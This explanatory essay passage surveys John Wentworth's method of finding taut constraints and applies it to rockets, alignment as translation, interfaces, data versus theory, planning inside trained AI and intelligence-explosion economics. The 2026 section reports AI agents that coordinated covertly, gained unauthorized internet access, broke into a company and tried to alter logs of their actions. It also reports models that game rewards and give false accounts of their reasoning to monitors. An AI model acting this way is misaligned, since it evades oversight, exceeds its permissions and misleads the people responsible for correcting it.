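The correction does not affect his conclusion. Raising one kilogram by 100 km takes about 1 megajoule of energy, and giving it orbital speed takes about 30. These figures support the conclusion better than the failures of the balloon and the tower do, because a different list of naive ideas might have failed in different ways.

The bottleneck is turning energy into speed, not the energy itself. Thirty megajoules is about 8 kilowatt-hours, which costs a dollar or two as household electricity. But a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 3.5 km/s needs about half a kilogram of propellant to send one kilogram up to 100 km, and more than eight kilograms to bring it to orbital speed, even ignoring air resistance and the weight of the tanks.

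Wentworth next looks for "loopholes" in the constraint, meaning efficient ways to gain sideways speed, and examines how they fail. The gun and the tether are two such attempts. A gun with a one-kilometer barrel would have to accelerate the object at about 3,100 times gravity, and a tether of the same length would subject it to about 6,200 times gravity, so both are limited by how much acceleration the cargo can survive. One loophole in that limit is to send only very sturdy cargo. Another is to use a longer track, but keeping the acceleration down to three times gravity would take more than 1,000 km of it.

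Mathematicians similarly alternate between trying to prove a statement and looking for a counterexample. Each failed attempt at one suggests how to approach the other. A type of counterexample that blocks many proofs is a taut constraint, while one that several proofs easily avoid is slack. Wentworth calls this relationship duality, because solutions limit which constraints matter just as constraints limit which solutions work. He uses the word more loosely than in linear programming, where a problem and its dual have the same optimal value. Alternating between proofs and counterexamples doesn't guarantee finding either.

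Wentworth has also taught this procedure in SERI MATS, a training program for AI alignment researchers. In *MATS Models*, he describes using its summer 2022 session to test his ideas about producing strong researchers. In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, RohanS (2022), a trainee in a later group, describes a workshop in which some participants proposed ways to align AI and others tried to break the proposals. Wentworth told them to treat recurring failures as taut constraints. RohanS comments on how useful many of the workshops were, but not on that one. Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had probably needed more time than he gave them.

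## Scarce resources in AI and alignment research

Wentworth also used the method to explain why alignment is hard. *Alignment as Translation*, which he posted in March 2020, starts from two constraints on what software can do: computing power and data, including sensor readings. Technology keeps making both cheaper, so Wentworth asks which other constraint would become taut if both were free.

Software with unlimited computing power and information could model the world atom by atom and predict almost anything in it. People would still have to specify what they wanted, and they rarely want anything they could describe in atoms. For example, a gardener wants a healthy oak, but a model made only of atoms has no category for oaks. Wentworth calls whatever translates between what people want and the model's terms an interface, and he considers this translation the central problem of alignment.

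### Refrigerators, lawyers and neural networks

A companion post, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, begins with a refrigerator that the designer Don Norman once owned. It had controls labeled "freezer" and "refrigerator", but neither did what its label suggested. One set the only thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the two compartments.

Suppose the machine makes 10 units of cold air and sends 60% to the freezer, so the freezer gets 6 and the other compartment gets 4. To get 8 units in the freezer without changing the other compartment, the owner has to raise the total to 12 and the freezer's share to two thirds. Raising only the total to 12 gives the freezer 7.2 and the other compartment 4.8, and raising only the freezer's share to 80% gives them 8 and 2.

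Better labels would solve Norman's refrigerator problem because a refrigerator is simple. Explaining contract law would take a whole book, so people hire a lawyer. Wentworth infers scarcity from the high pay of lawyers, accountants, lobbyists and programmers, as he does with coordination. Lawyers' pay is weaker evidence than programmers', because licensing also limits how many people may practice law. He expects a neural network's internal structure to match people's wishes far less well than a refrigerator's does.

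A LessWrong reviewer liked the post but asked, "What is not an interface?" A programming language is an interface to machine code, a janitor is an interface to brooms and buckets, and a fruit translates what a plant makes into something animals can eat. If everything is an interface, calling interfaces scarce means only that goods and services are hard to produce. The claim is informative if one holds a machine's abilities fixed and improves only how people convey what they want. Norman's refrigerator would then work much better, so its interface was a taut constraint. The same change would not help a refrigerator too weak to freeze anything.

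### Who does the translating

Wentworth considers several ways to translate human wishes into a form a powerful AI can use. Programmers already do this by hand, slowly and with many errors. Better programming tools would help, but someone would first have to define concepts like "tree" in terms of physical measurements. Training on examples works only if the system generalizes from them as a person would. Rewarding good results requires a way to recognize them, which is as hard as specifying them.

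The remaining option is for the AI to do the translating. People would then have to convey only one instruction, roughly "learn what we mean". But they can't use the AI to translate that instruction, because it doesn't yet know they want it to translate anything. Wentworth compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers who don't realize they are in a language lesson.

One reader doubted that an AI would think in atoms, since people use concepts at many levels and an AI probably would too. Wentworth agreed that AI systems with limited resources often would, but said this makes translation easier only to the extent that the AI's concepts resemble human ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* later described an extreme case in which a faithful translation of a human concept is too long to fit inside the AI. The proof in *Natural Latents* about translating between two agents' concepts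 addresses the opposite case, in which translation is possible.

### Slow, reversible AI

Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the argument but doubted that translation was the central problem. If bad translation were the main danger, he argued, people could give the AI an undo button and make it act slowly, which he guessed would eliminate about 95% of the problems. He worried more about an AI that pursues a goal and therefore stops people from pressing the button. Wentworth replied that an AI doesn't need a goal to be dangerous if it can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to intervene.

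Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about the remaining 5%. Suppose an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake, but can expect about 100 in the next million tasks. People can repair those mistakes if every action is reversible, but otherwise the company has learned very little from testing. Wentworth expected that an AI slow enough for people to check would be too expensive to compete, while Shah thought the cost was affordable.

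Shah also hoped that people could use an AI that avoids 95% of the problems to build one that avoids 99%. Wentworth thought that such an AI might deliver only a tenth of the possible value, which might be enough to reach 96%, and that later rounds would bring even less. He added that people can't use a 95% accurate dictionary to find its own errors. Shah conceded that the first attempt would probably fail, but thought people could unplug the system and try again.

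### The prediction in 2026

Ordinary language has become a much better interface than Wentworth expected. In 2020 he thought that programming by example would stay in niche uses, and he hoped that theoretical advances would lead to new programming languages. Instead, companies trained neural networks on huge numbers of examples, and people now instruct them in plain English. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes research staff who delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

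The same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In one incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI assigned cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

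Doubts about control now also limit releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Making those models more capable would add little to what the public can use until the companies solve the control problem.

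That supports Wentworth's claim that alignment would become a taut constraint, but it is less clear that the problem is translation. His argument about rewards has held up well. Mills reports that models trained by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable. But agents that break out of isolation may understand the instruction and still pursue something else. Mills's sources also say that some models give false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors, which is closer to Shah's worry about the undo button than to a mistranslation.

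Wentworth's starting assumption that computing power and information are slack has held up less well. Each unit of computing power has become cheaper, but AI companies use so much more of it that the constraint remains taut. Information is not slack either. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. The interface therefore became a bottleneck for the strongest models while computing power and information were still constraints.

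### Data without a theory

Wentworth also treats theory and data as two constraints on useful insight, with "theory" covering background knowledge, interpretation and model-building. He illustrates this with a legend about the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the American military recorded where returning planes had bullet holes during the Second World War, and commanders wanted to add armor where the holes were most common. Wald advised adding it where holes were rare, because planes hit there had not come back.

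Suppose enemy fire hits 50 planes in the engine, bringing down 40, and another 50 in the body, bringing down 5. Then 10 planes return with engine hits and 45 with body hits. The commanders' plan would save at most 5 planes, while armor on the engines could save up to 40.

Data was the taut constraint for Wald, because collecting it took people at many airfields, while the reasoning probably took him a day at most. Wentworth argues that the internet reversed this by making data very easy to share. Biologists have huge collections of data on genes and proteins but comparatively few cures, and he would bet that all the data needed to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease is already online. In his account, data science arose because companies had piles of data they didn't know how to use.

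One reader replied that data may be easy to obtain but is still hard to absorb, and that people have to organize it before they can see a pattern. Wentworth agreed that there was such a step and gave an example of how to notice that a theory is missing. If 400 people sign up for an app each day and decide independently, the daily total should typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400. Sign-ups at an app he knew of varied far more than this rule predicts, so something had to be affecting many users at once, and it turned out to be overloaded servers.

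Wentworth expects the shortage of theory to be hard to fix with money, because a buyer who can't recognize good theory can't tell which expert to pay. Buyers may not even realize they need an expert. In the story of Abraham Wald, the commanders saw no need for one because their own plan, to armor bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes, seemed obvious. People therefore need broad background knowledge of their own.

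AI has since made one kind of theory, mathematical proof, much more plentiful. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and Mills notes that an OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Proofs avoid the difficulty with buying expertise, because people can check a proof they couldn't have found themselves. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. Testing a theory of Alzheimer's would require new experiments, so data could become the taut constraint again even if Wentworth is right that the clues are already online.

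Alignment research also lacks an easy way to check answers. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did, so theory is becoming less scarce there too. But a researcher who asks an AI whether a safety method works has to judge the answer, and some current systems misrepresent their own work. The ability to recognize a good theory remains scarce, which Wentworth had already given as the reason money can't reliably buy one.

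### Planning inside a trained AI

Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) applies the method to what AI systems might learn to do internally. It begins with a trip to the grocery store. A busy person with a dozen stores nearby first looks for a free hour and then picks whichever store is convenient. Time is the taut constraint, like the flight in Wentworth's holiday plans, and location is slack, like the ride to the airport.

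The same person can use this rule for meetings, workouts and vacations, because a shortage of time affects all of them. Rules of this kind depend on the surroundings but not much on the goal. A planner can also produce them for an unfamiliar problem by relaxation, which means ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to help choose which path to try.

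Wentworth expects training to favor a single planning process that accepts many different goals, for two reasons:

- Training tends to produce compact solutions, and one general planner takes less space than a separate routine for each task.
- Planning involves smaller plans. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one to San Francisco, and can use the same process with a different destination.

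If an AI contains such a process, researchers might be able to align the AI by locating the process and giving it a new goal. An AI that learned to plan in this way might also suddenly become much more capable.

Ivan Vendrov, who had previously argued that training does not favor search, said the post had substantially changed his mind. He still rejected the argument from compactness. If training found compact solutions, he wrote, engineers should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. He also pointed out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, don't feed their results back through the same layers. According to *Searching for Search*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, a transformer's fixed number of layers therefore caps how many steps it can take in a row,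 and it has to learn a procedure again in every layer that uses it. It might rely on a "giant bag of heuristics" and do nothing like search.

Later models partly avoid the cap by writing out their reasoning. Each word becomes input for the next, so the model can repeat a step as often as needed. People can also give one model very different goals in plain language, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument. But a large enough collection of special-purpose rules could produce similar behavior, so this flexibility doesn't show that the model contains a separate planner whose goal researchers could replace.

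### Market efficiency and takeoff

Wentworth says he wrote the series mainly because of the debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a comparatively gradual takeoff, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, expects an abrupt one. Each compares AI with past cases that favor his view. Wentworth argues that similar cases usually share a constraint, so it is useful to ask whether that constraint will also be taut for AI.

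Wentworth thinks Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about market efficiency. When many investors look for profitable improvements, none of them should expect to find a huge one that everyone else has missed. If this constraint is taut, AI companies will find and use each small advance before anyone can make a sudden leap. Wentworth reads Christiano as relying on it, probably with financial markets in mind. Yudkowsky thinks it is fairly slack, and wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* partly to show how often people leave large gains unclaimed.

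Chan and colleagues describe recent AI progress as rapid but largely steady. That fits Christiano's view, but progress would also be steady if it depended mainly on computing power and companies kept adding more at a steady rate. The two explanations differ on what happens when AI takes over AI research, because the supply of researchers could then grow enormously while the number of chips stays almost the same.

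### Can researchers replace computing power?

How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek by measuring how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their main model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so when relative wages double, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee.

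The alternative model counts experiments close in size to the largest current models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the elasticity in the aspirin example.

The table shows why the difference matters. It applies the production function from the aspirin discussion, with equal weights, to a company that gets 100 times as much research labor but no additional computing power.

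| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 35 times | no limit |

The elasticity of 0.7 is an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which considers even that value low enough to stop a software-only acceleration.

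Whitfill and Wu treat their results as tentative. They have only 27 observations, and they assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they warn could make their near-zero estimate badly wrong.

In newer work, Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may not reveal what works at full scale, although researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones. Historical estimates of the returns to research suggest that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared after full automation.

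Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes that one such bottleneck is the ability to divide research among many workers and combine their results. In his model, as in the aspirin example, the scarcer input determines how fast research advances. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because each round of changes depends on the results of the last. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but automation could make parallelization the tighter one. An acceleration would then continue only if ways of working in parallel improved fast enough, and he notes that hardly anyone has measured how fast they improve.

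American export controls may provide some evidence that computing power is a taut constraint for the Chinese AI company Moonshot. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites anonymous sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

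It is less informative about the elasticity. If Moonshot keeps half of its computing power in overseas data centers, a halved pace would mean that nothing else can replace what it loses. If the share is nine tenths, a halved pace would mean that the company expects to make up for much of the loss in other ways. Moonshot needs chips both for research and to train its models, so even knowing the exact share would not separate the two uses.

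Another Chinese company, Z.AI, is short of more than one input. It has delayed a model with about three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), partly because American companies have become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. The new chip rule could delay it further. Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. If so, better ideas can make up for some of the missing computing power.
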